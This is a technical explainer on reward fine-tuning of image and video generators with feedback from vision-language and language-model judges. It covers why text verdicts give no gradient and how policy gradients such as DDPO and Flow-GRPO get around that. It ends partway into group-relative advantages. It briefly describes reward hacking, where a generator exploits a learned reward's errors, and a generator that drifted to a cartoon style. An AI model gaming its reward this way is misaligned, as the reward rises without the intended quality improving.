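# Fine-tuning generative models on feedback from vision-language and language models when the reward has no gradient

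## Background on generators, judges and two ways to estimate a gradient

Developers usually build an image, video or text generator in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of examples. During fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, toward a goal that imitation alone does not reach, such as making pictures that contain what the user asked for. The feedback for fine-tuning often comes from another AI model, either a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text, or a vision-language model (VLM), which also takes images or video as input.

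Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a dolphin riding a bike". The generator produces a picture, a VLM receives the picture along with the question of whether it matches the request, and the VLM prints "no". That word now has to change the generator's weights so that later pictures are more likely to earn a "yes". The prompt is a real one. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained on prompts that paired common animals with unlikely activities, and the generator they started from had a success rate of zero on this one. (Their VLM described each picture and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt, which is more roundabout than a yes-or-no question but raises the same difficulty.)

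The generator is the model being trained, and the judge is the model that evaluates its outputs. The verdict is whatever the judge returns, here a "no". Training needs a number, so a rule converts the verdict into a reward, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. If every operation between the weights and the final number is differentiable, backpropagation passes derivatives backward through those operations to find the direction to change each weight to raise the number. When the number is a reward for a picture, this calculation uses the reward gradient, the derivative of the reward with respect to the picture, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the reward. A judge's printed answer, such as "no", does not provide this derivative.

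### How the generator makes a picture

Most image and video generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. Both turn random noise into an image or video over a series of denoising steps, usually in a compressed representation that a decoder then expands into pixels.

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled. In the notation of Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, the spoiled picture is

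$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows, so that at the last level $T$ almost nothing but noise remains. The network sees $x_t$ and tries to predict $\epsilon$, and the training loss is the squared error of that prediction. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$, and at each step the network's prediction gives the mean $\mu_\theta$ of a slightly cleaner picture, to which the sampler adds a little fresh noise:

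$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)+\sigma_t\,\epsilon_t.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the prompt. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the trainer knows, so the trainer can compute exactly how probable that step was. But nobody can calculate the exact probability of the finished picture, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every route from noise that could have ended there.

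Flow models learn a velocity. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each training point lies on the straight line between a picture $x$ and noise $\epsilon$, at $x_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$, and the network learns the velocity along that line, $\epsilon-x$. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and moves to $t=0$ in small steps of size $\Delta$, subtracting $\Delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$ at each step, where $v_\theta$ is the learned velocity. The steps have to be small because the learned velocity is accurate only locally. Samplers typically take 32 or 64 steps, though developers can distil a model into one that needs between one and four. A rollout is one complete generation, from initial noise to finished output. With a many-step sampler, rollouts usually account for most of the compute used in reward training.

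The standard flow sampler adds no noise during sampling, so the starting noise determines the whole image and the individual steps have no useful probabilities. Some training methods need those probabilities. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes how one such method, Flow-GRPO, obtains them by adding randomness to the sampler.

### What the judge computes

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A VLM typically puts a visual encoder in front of an LLM, so that the picture enters the same computation as the question. Given everything so far, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called the softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

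$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Separate code then picks a token, either the most probable one or one sampled according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a judge assigns a logit of 1 to "Yes" and 2 to "No", and every other token has negligible probability. The probability of "Yes" is then 0.27, and a rule that picks the most probable token prints "No". If the generator improves the picture a little and the logit for "Yes" rises to 1.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.38, but the rule still prints "No".

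The same judge can supply two kinds of reward. A sampled score comes from the text the judge generates, such as a "7" on a ten-point scale. A token-probability score comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to tokens before it picks one. *TOPReward* (2026), for example, scores videos of robots by the probability of the token "True". The choice matters because the judge's computation is differentiable only up to the softmax, so the token-probability score has a usable gradient and the sampled score does not.

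### What reward fine-tuning maximises

The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original generator:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}[\,r(x,c)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big].$$

The first term averages the reward $r$ over the pictures $x$ that the generator produces for prompt $c$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, the average of $\log\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$ over the fine-tuned generator's outputs. It is zero if the fine-tuned and original generators have the same distribution, and large when the fine-tuned one often produces pictures that the original would almost never produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

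The penalty is there because the judge makes mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a generator trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward's errors. This is called reward hacking, and it means that the reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give the distribution that maximises this objective. It is the original one, reweighted:

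$$p^*(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}.$$

With a yes-or-no reward, the odds of a matching picture go up by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. If the original generator matches the prompt 1% of the time, $\beta=1$ raises that to 2.7% and $\beta=0.2$ raises it to 60%. The relative proportions of the matching pictures don't change, so in theory the fine-tuned generator keeps all the variety of the original within the set that the judge accepts. A picture that the original could never produce stays at probability zero whatever the reward.

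Black and colleagues maximised the expected reward without a KL penalty, and nearly all their samples became cartoon-like, although no one had requested that style. They suspected either that the pretraining data showed animals doing human things mostly in cartoons, or that simple cartoons were easier for their VLM to recognise.

### Two ways to estimate the gradient

The KL penalty involves only the two generators, both of which the trainer holds. The hard part is the expected reward. Leaving out the prompt, the trainer needs

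$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)],$$

and can only estimate it from samples. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, sort the available estimators by where they put the derivative: on the path that leads through the sample to the reward, or on the probability of the sample.

The **pathwise estimator** differentiates the reward. It requires a way of writing the sample as a differentiable function of the weights and some independent noise, $x=g(\epsilon,\theta)$. For an image generator, $g$ is the entire run of denoising steps. The chain rule then gives

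$$\nabla_\theta F=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla_x r(x)\;\nabla_\theta\, g(\epsilon,\theta)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_x r(x)$ is the reward gradient, and the method cannot work without a usable one. Machine-learning papers also call this method the reparameterisation trick.

The **score-function estimator** leaves the reward alone and differentiates the log-probability of the sample. The derivation takes three lines:

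$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta F&=\int r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\,dx\\
&=\int r(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\,dx\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line moves the derivative inside the integral, where it acts on $p_\theta$ because $r$ does not depend on the weights. The second uses the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$. The third recognises the result as an average over samples. In words: generate something, look up its reward, and push the weights toward making that sample more probable, in proportion to the reward. (The "score" in the name is the statistician's word for $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ and has no connection with a judge's score.)

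Several groups derived this estimator independently in the 1960s, one of them for the design of nuclear reactors. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE, and it is the basic form of the policy gradient. It uses only the reward's value, so it works with a black-box reward, one that training can query but does not differentiate. It also requires the probability of the sample. This is easy to compute for a text generator, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a diffusion model, the trainer can use the probabilities of the denoising steps instead of the probability of the finished picture.

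### A reward with a step in it

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. Let the "picture" be a single number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu=-1$ and standard deviation 1, and let the judge output yes if $x$ is above 0. The reward is 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is the only trainable weight. The expected reward is the probability that $x$ is above 0, which is 0.159. Its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is the height of the bell curve at 0, which is 0.242, so increasing $\mu$ raises the expected reward.

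The pathwise estimator writes $x=\mu+\epsilon$ and differentiates the reward at each sample. The reward is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its derivative is 0 at $x=-2$, $x=-0.1$ and $x=0.5$, and practically no sample lands exactly on the jump. The estimate is therefore 0 every time. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) analyse this example in general form in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* and point out that the gradient estimates also have zero variance. Checking their spread would therefore not reveal the problem.

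For the score-function estimator, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\mu$ is $x-\mu$, which is $x+1$ here. A sample at $x=0.5$ contributes $1\times1.5=1.5$, and any sample below the threshold contributes 0. The average over many samples is 0.242, the correct gradient.

This estimate is noisy. The square of one sample's contribution averages 0.401, and subtracting $0.242^2$ leaves a variance of 0.342. A single sample therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.585, more than twice the true value of 0.242. Even with only one weight and one number, getting the standard error down to 10% of the true value takes about 580 samples.

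The trainer can reduce this noise by subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the reward. Any constant leaves the estimate unbiased because $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ averages to zero. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.159 reduces the number of samples needed to about 410, and the best constant, about 0.40, reduces it to about 310. However, Mohamed and colleagues show that the score-function estimator's variance tends to grow with the number of dimensions, whereas the pathwise estimator's variance has a bound that depends only on how steeply the reward can change. This is a strong argument for differentiating the reward when it is smooth.

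The pathwise estimator can still be unreliable after the step is smoothed. If a steep sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x/0.01})$, replaces the jump, the pathwise estimate is correct on average. But only about one sample in twenty falls within 0.1 of the threshold, where the slope reaches 25, and every other sample contributes less than 0.005. About six in ten batches of ten samples have none in that band, so they give estimates near zero with almost no variance across their samples. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it with a similar sigmoid but finds that it matters little on standard robot-control tasks. The sigmoid is relevant to judges because a softmax over two tokens is exactly a sigmoid in the difference between their logits, though its steepness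 as a function of the picture depends on the judge.

The score-function estimate can also be zero. If the mean moves from $-1$ to $-5$, only one sample in 3.5 million earns any reward, and the estimate stays at zero until such a sample is drawn. The prompt for a dolphin riding a bike was in roughly this position. Black and colleagues judged that training on this prompt alone would probably never have improved its images, and they attributed the improvement to the generator carrying over what it had learned from easier prompts.

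Developers have four main ways of training a generator under these conditions:

- **Policy gradients over denoising steps** treat the reward as a black box and make the steps of well-rewarded rollouts more probable, as Black and colleagues did.
- **Training on finished outputs** applies a loss close to the generator's ordinary training loss to its own outputs, weighting them by reward or contrasting preferred ones with rejected ones.
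- **Backpropagation through the judge** takes a token-probability score and passes its gradient back into the generator, which *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) does for video through the last few denoising steps.
- **A surrogate reward** is a differentiable model that learns to imitate the black-box reward and then supplies the missing gradient, the route that *TDM-R1* (2026) takes for generators with very few steps.

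## Why a judge that answers in words gives no gradient

Papers on reward fine-tuning often describe VLM and LLM judges as non-differentiable. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that VLM judges' "reliance on discrete text generation often renders gradient propagation impractical". Yet the same paper fine-tunes an image generator by backpropagating through HPSv3, a judge built on a seven-billion-parameter VLM. This works because HPSv3 generates no text and instead returns a number from a small output layer. Whether a judge has a usable gradient depends on how the trainer reads out its answer and whether the trainer has the judge's weights.

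Everything inside the judge from the pixels to the logits is differentiable, since developers trained it by backpropagation in the first place. (Saving the picture to an ordinary image file on the way would break the chain, because the file stores rounded integers.) If the reward $r$ depends on the logits $z_i$, the chain rule gives the reward gradient as

$$\nabla_x r=\sum_i \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_x z_i(x).$$

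Turning the judge's answer into text makes $\partial r/\partial z_i$ zero almost everywhere. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the trainer cannot compute $\nabla_x z_i$. Nearly every case below has one of these two problems.

### Choosing a token

Suppose a judge scores pictures from 0 to 5, and for one picture it gives probability 0.55 to "3" and 0.45 to "4". A small edit to the picture changes these to 0.52 and 0.48. If the code prints the most probable token, the score is 3 both before and after the edit. The expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, rises from $3\times0.55+4\times0.45=3.45$ to $3\times0.52+4\times0.48=3.48$.

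The expected score also has a gradient. If token $i$ stands for the score $s_i$ and has probability $p_i$, the expected score is $S=\sum_i s_ip_i$, and differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(s_i-S).$$

For the unedited picture, this derivative is $0.45\times0.55\approx0.25$ for the "4" logit and about $-0.25$ for the "3" logit. Backpropagation therefore computes how to change the pixels to raise the "4" logit and lower the "3" logit.

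Sampling the token instead of taking the most probable one does not help much. The printed score is then randomly 3 or 4, and its average over many samples approaches the expected score. But a single sample has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the difference to detect is 0.03. The trainer would have to score each version of the picture about 550 times just to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.03. Reading the probabilities gives each version's expected score in one pass.

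### Parsing the text, and reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write more than one token, so a program has to find the number in their text. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open VLM Qwen3-VL to evaluate camera images of robots at work. They trained three versions. The first returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The second estimates progress from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The third compares the current frame with an earlier one and returns +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is. All three write ordinary text, which a fixed parser converts into a number, and a comparison without a valid choice counts as 0.

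A parser takes characters and returns a number, so it has no derivative with respect to the picture. A trainer who wants the gradient has to bypass the parser and the token choice, and use the judge's token probabilities at the position that distinguishes the scores. If the judge's vocabulary splits numbers into digits, that position is the digit after the decimal point, because ten of the eleven progress scores begin with the token "0".

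Reasoning is harder to get around. Wu and colleagues have the comparison model write a short physical comparison of the frames before its verdict. Each token of that text is a discrete choice that depends on the picture, and the verdict depends on all of them. If $y$ is the written reasoning and $S(x,y)$ is the expected score once the judge has written it, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y}[S(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla_x S(x,y)+S(x,y)\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

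The first term differentiates the verdict while holding the judge's text fixed. The second accounts for how the picture affects that text. It is the score-function estimator again, applied to the judge's text instead of the generator's picture, and it has the same noise. Backpropagating from the verdict alone gives only the first term, which can be very small. Once the reasoning includes a sentence such as "the cup is on the wrong side", the verdict is nearly certain and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it.

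### Describing the picture and comparing descriptions

For their animal prompts, Black and colleagues computed the reward from a written description of the picture. They gave the picture to LLaVA, a VLM, and asked "what is happening in this image?". LLaVA wrote a short description, and a second network, BERTScore, compared it with the original prompt. BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context. Its recall version, which they used, finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities. If the prompt mentions a bicycle and the description leaves it out, the score therefore falls, while extra details in the description have little effect.

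Both networks are differentiable, but only a string of words passes between them. The reward stays constant until the picture changes enough for LLaVA to choose a different word, then jumps. Black and colleagues caution that small changes in BERTScore can correspond to large differences in relevance, so the size of a jump is hard to interpret.

No simple fix recovers the gradient of this reward. A trainer with access to LLaVA's weights could instead use as the reward the log-probability that LLaVA assigns to the original prompt as a description of the picture. The prompt is fixed, so nothing has to be sampled, and the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities is differentiable. But this is a different reward, and it may rank pictures differently.

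### Checklists and rankings

Some judges answer many small questions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, fine-tuned a VLM to answer 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, or 64 about a video, covering matters such as composition, quality and fidelity. The reward is a weighted count of the yeses:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[A_i=\text{"yes"}].$$

Here $A_i$ is the answer to question $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise. To find the weights $w_i$ for images, Xu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 44,000 image pairs with known human preferences. The regression predicts which image in a pair people preferred from the differences between the answers for the two images.

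With 61 questions the reward can take a huge number of values, so it looks almost continuous. It still has no slope, because each indicator is flat until its answer flips, and a sum of flat pieces is flat. Replacing each indicator with the probability $p_i$ of a yes fixes this. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, question $i$ then contributes

$$w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_x\big(z_i^{\text{yes}}-z_i^{\text{no}}\big)$$

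to the gradient. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when the judge is evenly split and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so other things being equal the questions that are nearly undecided dominate. The weights may also need refitting, since Xu and colleagues fitted them to hard answers.

A ranking judge returns even less about each image. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang et al., 2025) presents UnifiedReward, a VLM trained to either score one output or compare two. Its comparisons follow a fixed format, "image X is better than image Y", where X and Y are the images' numbers. This verdict contains no reward for either image and is the same however close the comparison was.

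No gradient passes through the choice of the token that names the winner. A trainer with the judge's weights could instead use that token's probability, which depends smoothly on both pictures. Its gradient would show how to change the first picture to win the comparison and the second to lose it. Wang and colleagues didn't need this gradient because they trained on pairs of outputs, which requires only knowing which output is better. They used the comparisons to sort a generator's outputs into winners and losers, scored each output individually, and paired the highest-scoring winner with the lowest-scoring loser.

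### Detectors, counters and text readers

Many rewards come from a program that uses a specialised vision model. The simplest have no neural network at all: Black and colleagues also trained a generator to make pictures whose JPEG files were as small as possible, or as large as possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained on two more useful ones. For a prompt that specifies a number of objects, an object detector counts them and the reward is

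$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number in the picture and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt. Three clocks instead of four earn 0.75. For a prompt that asks for a sign with certain words on it, a text reader transcribes the sign and the reward is $\max(1-N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$. Here $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that would correct the sign, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters in the requested words. A sign with "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" also earns 0.75. It goes on earning 0.75 as the generator adds the missing stroke to the F, until the text reader switches to E and the reward jumps to 1.

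A detector computes smooth confidence values before it counts objects. *Selftok* (Huawei's Selftok Team, 2025) used a confidence threshold of 0.6, so a half-formed clock whose confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.59 adds nothing to the count. A reward built from the confidences themselves would recover some gradient, but the detector also discards boxes and duplicates, and these steps are also discrete.

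*TDM-R1* lists object counts, correct text rendering and people's yes-or-no preferences as essentially non-differentiable rewards. That is accurate for these rewards as usually defined, but they can still be good rewards. *Selftok* reports that training with a detector as the reward raised its score on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, from 74 to 95. Training with a VLM that answered questions about the picture raised its score on a different benchmark, DPG-Bench, only from 81.80 to 85.57. The comparison is uneven because the DPG-Bench score had less room to rise and because GenEval itself uses a detector to score images. Detectors also give wrong results when one object partly hides another, as Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*.

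### Closed models

If the judge is available only through an API, the trainer sends a picture and receives text. Only the company that runs the model could backpropagate through it. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which lets the trainer compute the expected scores of 3.45 and 3.48 in the example above. These scores make the reward finer-grained, but the trainer still gets no gradient.

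The trainer could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and requesting a new score. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so one gradient would take that many queries, and the printed score would rarely change. The practical alternative is to train a surrogate reward on the API's answers.

Price and coarse answers are problems even for methods that need only the reward's value. Tang and colleagues decided against closed VLMs because of the cost of querying the judge so often during training. When Xu and colleagues compared judges on pairs of outputs, GPT-4o and Gemini produced so many ties that one of the accuracy measures had to exclude their ties.

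### Judges that keep their gradient

Older image judges compute a score without producing text. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures, and its score is a scaled dot product of the picture and text vectors. Every step from the pixels to the score is differentiable.

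A VLM can work in a similar way if developers replace the layer that produces token logits. Tang and colleagues did this to build SpatialScore, which checks whether objects are where the prompt places them. They replaced the language output of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a small reward head. A special token at the end of the input attends to the picture and the prompt, and the head converts that token's final vector into the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over scores. A score sampled from this distribution is still differentiable, because it equals the mean plus the standard deviation times independent noise, which is the form the pathwise estimator needs.

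The head has to be trained to output a meaningful score, and Tang and colleagues trained it on 80,000 pairs of pictures. For each pair, GPT-5 wrote a prompt with several spatial relations, then altered one or more of them, for example by moving an object from left to right. An image generator made a picture from each version, and human reviewers removed pairs in which the picture from the original prompt did not match that prompt. Training pushed the score of that picture above the score of the one from the altered prompt.

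SpatialScore therefore has a reward gradient, but Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their generator with a policy gradient, which uses only the score's value. *Flow-GRPO* does the same with PickScore, and Black and colleagues did so with an aesthetic scorer, a linear model on top of CLIP. In all three cases, the training method treats the reward as a black box, but a different method could use its gradient.

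Memory is often the reason not to backpropagate through the judge. Backpropagation has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every layer it passes through. For an image generator, those layers include the judge, the decoder that produces the pixels and at least some of the denoising steps. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* measures peak memory for one update on a single 1024 by 1024 pixel image. A judge that reads the generator's compressed representation without decoding it needed 51.4% less than HPSv3.

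Memory limits are tighter for video. *Diffusion-DRF* describes backpropagation through both its judge and the full run of denoising steps as "prohibitively memory-intensive", although the generator has only 1.3 billion parameters and the judge seven billion. To save memory, it trains a lighter decoder, shows the judge only 10 of each video's 49 frames, and recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. Even so, each 80-gigabyte GPU handles only one video at a time. More hardware or a smaller judge would ease the memory limit, but neither would provide a gradient through a score the judge writes as text, such as "3".

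### Why developers still choose judges that write

A judge that reads instructions can be given a new criterion in its prompt, whereas a judge with a reward head measures one thing and has to be retrained on new data to measure another. Black and colleagues point out that any question could replace theirs, and that a language model could write the questions. Wang and colleagues put the criteria for UnifiedReward in its instructions and deliberately kept the different rating scales of their source datasets, so that one model could learn several of them. UnifiedReward can judge images, videos, and other models' answers to questions about them.

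An off-the-shelf VLM is also appealing because it needs no preference data, but developers lose this advantage if they fine-tune the judge. Wang and colleagues trained UnifiedReward on about 236,000 examples, and Xu and colleagues collected five million yes-or-no annotations for VisionReward, far more than the 80,000 pairs used for SpatialScore.

Prompting alone can also give a poor judge. On 365 test pairs from Tang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the spatially correct picture 60.2% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so 76.4% of the time. SpatialScore reached 95.8%, but it had an advantage because the test pairs were made in much the same way as its training pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model without that advantage, reached 95.1%. PickScore was right 50.9% of the time, which is about chance, so its gradient would be of little use for this task.

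Written answers are also easier to inspect. Xu and colleagues used a checklist with linear weights so that developers could see how much each question contributed to a reward. With it, they examined a generator fine-tuned on a popular human preference dataset and found that the training had shifted several fine-grained qualities unevenly. Explanations and written reasoning also help developers inspect a verdict, and may improve it.

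Developers can keep the gradient and most of these benefits by prompting an open VLM and reading the reward from its token probabilities. This doesn't work well when the judge needs long reasoning or is a closed model. The table shows where the gradient stops for each type of reward.

| Type of reward | What the judge returns | Where the gradient stops | Can the trainer recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
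| Printed score, as in Large Reward Models | A number in text | At the token choice, then at the parser | Yes, from the expected score, given the weights |
| Score after written reasoning | Text, then a verdict | At every token of the reasoning | Partly, by holding the reasoning fixed |
| Description compared with the prompt (LLaVA and BERTScore) | A sentence | At the words of the description | Only by switching to a related reward, such as the probability of the prompt |
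| Weighted checklist, as in VisionReward | 61 or 64 yes-or-no answers | At each answer | Yes, by using the probability of "yes" |
| Ranking, as in UnifiedReward | The number of the better output | At the token that names the winner | Yes, from that token's probability |
| Object count | A whole number | At the confidence threshold and the count | Partly, from the detector's confidences |
| Accuracy of rendered text | A string of characters | At the transcription and the edit count | Partly, from the text reader's character probabilities |
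| Any verdict from a closed model | Text, sometimes with token probabilities | At the API | No, though a surrogate reward can approximate it |
| CLIP-style score, as in PickScore | A continuous number | Nowhere | It is already available |
| VLM with a reward head, as in SpatialScore and HPSv3 | A continuous number | Nowhere | It is already available, if memory allows |

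## Reinforcing the sampling steps that led to good verdicts

Policy gradients use only the reward's value, so they work with every reward in the table above. The value can also come from a person. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, fine-tuned an image generator on the choices of one researcher, who compared 3,200 pairs of its images over about four hours.

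A policy gradient also uses less memory than backpropagating a reward through all the denoising steps. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) adds that this backpropagation can be numerically unstable.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

In 2023, Black and colleagues applied the score-function estimator to the denoising steps with an algorithm they called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). DDPO treats generation as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and its decision is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward arrives only after the last step.

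The probability of a whole rollout is then a product of step probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)=p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise $x_T$ does not depend on the weights, so its term disappears, and the score-function estimator becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

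Every term in the sum is easy to compute. Because each step is a normal draw, its log-probability is $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. The difference $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$ is just the noise $\sigma_t\epsilon_t$ that the sampler added, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\epsilon_t.$$

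If a picture earns a high reward, training moves the mean of each sampling step toward the random noise the sampler added at that step. If the picture earns less than the baseline, training moves the mean away from that noise.

This formula is only valid for rollouts from the current weights, and rollouts are expensive. To get several updates out of each batch, DDPO multiplies each step's contribution by an importance weight, the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it:

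$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}.$$

The correction becomes inaccurate as the two sets of weights move apart, so the trainer also clips the ratio. For each step, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the reward after subtracting a baseline and dividing by a standard deviation. Suppose a picture did well, so $A$ is positive. Once the ratio passes $1+\delta$, raising it further no longer increases the objective, and the step stops affecting the weights. For a picture that did badly, the same thing happens below $1-\delta$. Black and colleagues had to set $\delta$ to 0.0001, which is very small by the standards of reinforcement learning. They generated 256 pictures at a time, with 50 denoising steps each, and made four updates from each batch.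 Their baseline was a running average of the reward, kept separately for each prompt.

In their experiment with LLaVA as the judge, Black and colleagues combined 45 common animals with three activities ("riding a bike", "playing chess" and "washing dishes"). The pictures came to match their prompts much better. The improvement carried over to prompts with no initial successes, such as the dolphin on a bike, and to animals and objects outside the training set. It even reached a new activity, "taking an exam". For the LLaVA reward, they showed transfer beyond the training set only through sample pictures. They measured transfer only for their aesthetic reward, where it was strong for new animals and weaker for everyday objects.

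Fan and colleagues developed DPOK at about the same time and added a KL penalty. The penalty should compare the finished pictures of the fine-tuned and original generators, but their probabilities are unknown. Fan and colleagues prove that the divergence between finished pictures is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and they penalise that sum. At each step both generators produce a normal distribution with the same variance, so the divergence is a scaled squared distance between their predictions:

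$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

This is stricter than the ideal penalty because it also discourages a new route to a picture that the original generator would have made.

### Giving a flow model some randomness

DDPO cannot train a flow model using the model's standard, noise-free sampler, because there is no $\epsilon_t$ to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu and colleagues, May 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) solved this in nearly the same way.

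The ordinary flow step subtracts $\Delta\,v_\theta$ from the picture. Flow-GRPO replaces it with

$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_t\Big]+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon,\qquad \hat\epsilon_t=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the generator's estimate of the noise in the picture. The new term in the brackets removes slightly more of that noise than an ordinary step, and the last term replaces it with fresh noise. When the steps are small, the pictures at each noise level have the same distribution as with the deterministic sampler. Improving the noisy sampler should therefore also improve the deterministic one, which developers can go back to after training. Each step is again a draw from a normal distribution, so DDPO's ratio and clipping apply unchanged.

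Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and tried different values of $a$. With $a=0.1$, the rollouts were too similar and the reward rose slowly. With $a=0.7$, it rose much faster. Values well above 1 degraded the images so badly that they received no reward.

They also found that training works with low-quality pictures. Using 10 denoising steps instead of 40 during training made it more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step pictures have visible colour shifts and blurred details, but training only requires comparing the quality of pictures made for the same prompt. At test time the generator goes back to 40 steps.

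### Scoring each picture against its group

The "GRPO" in both names stands for group relative policy optimization, a method from the training of language models. The trainer generates a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and computes a group-relative advantage for each:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

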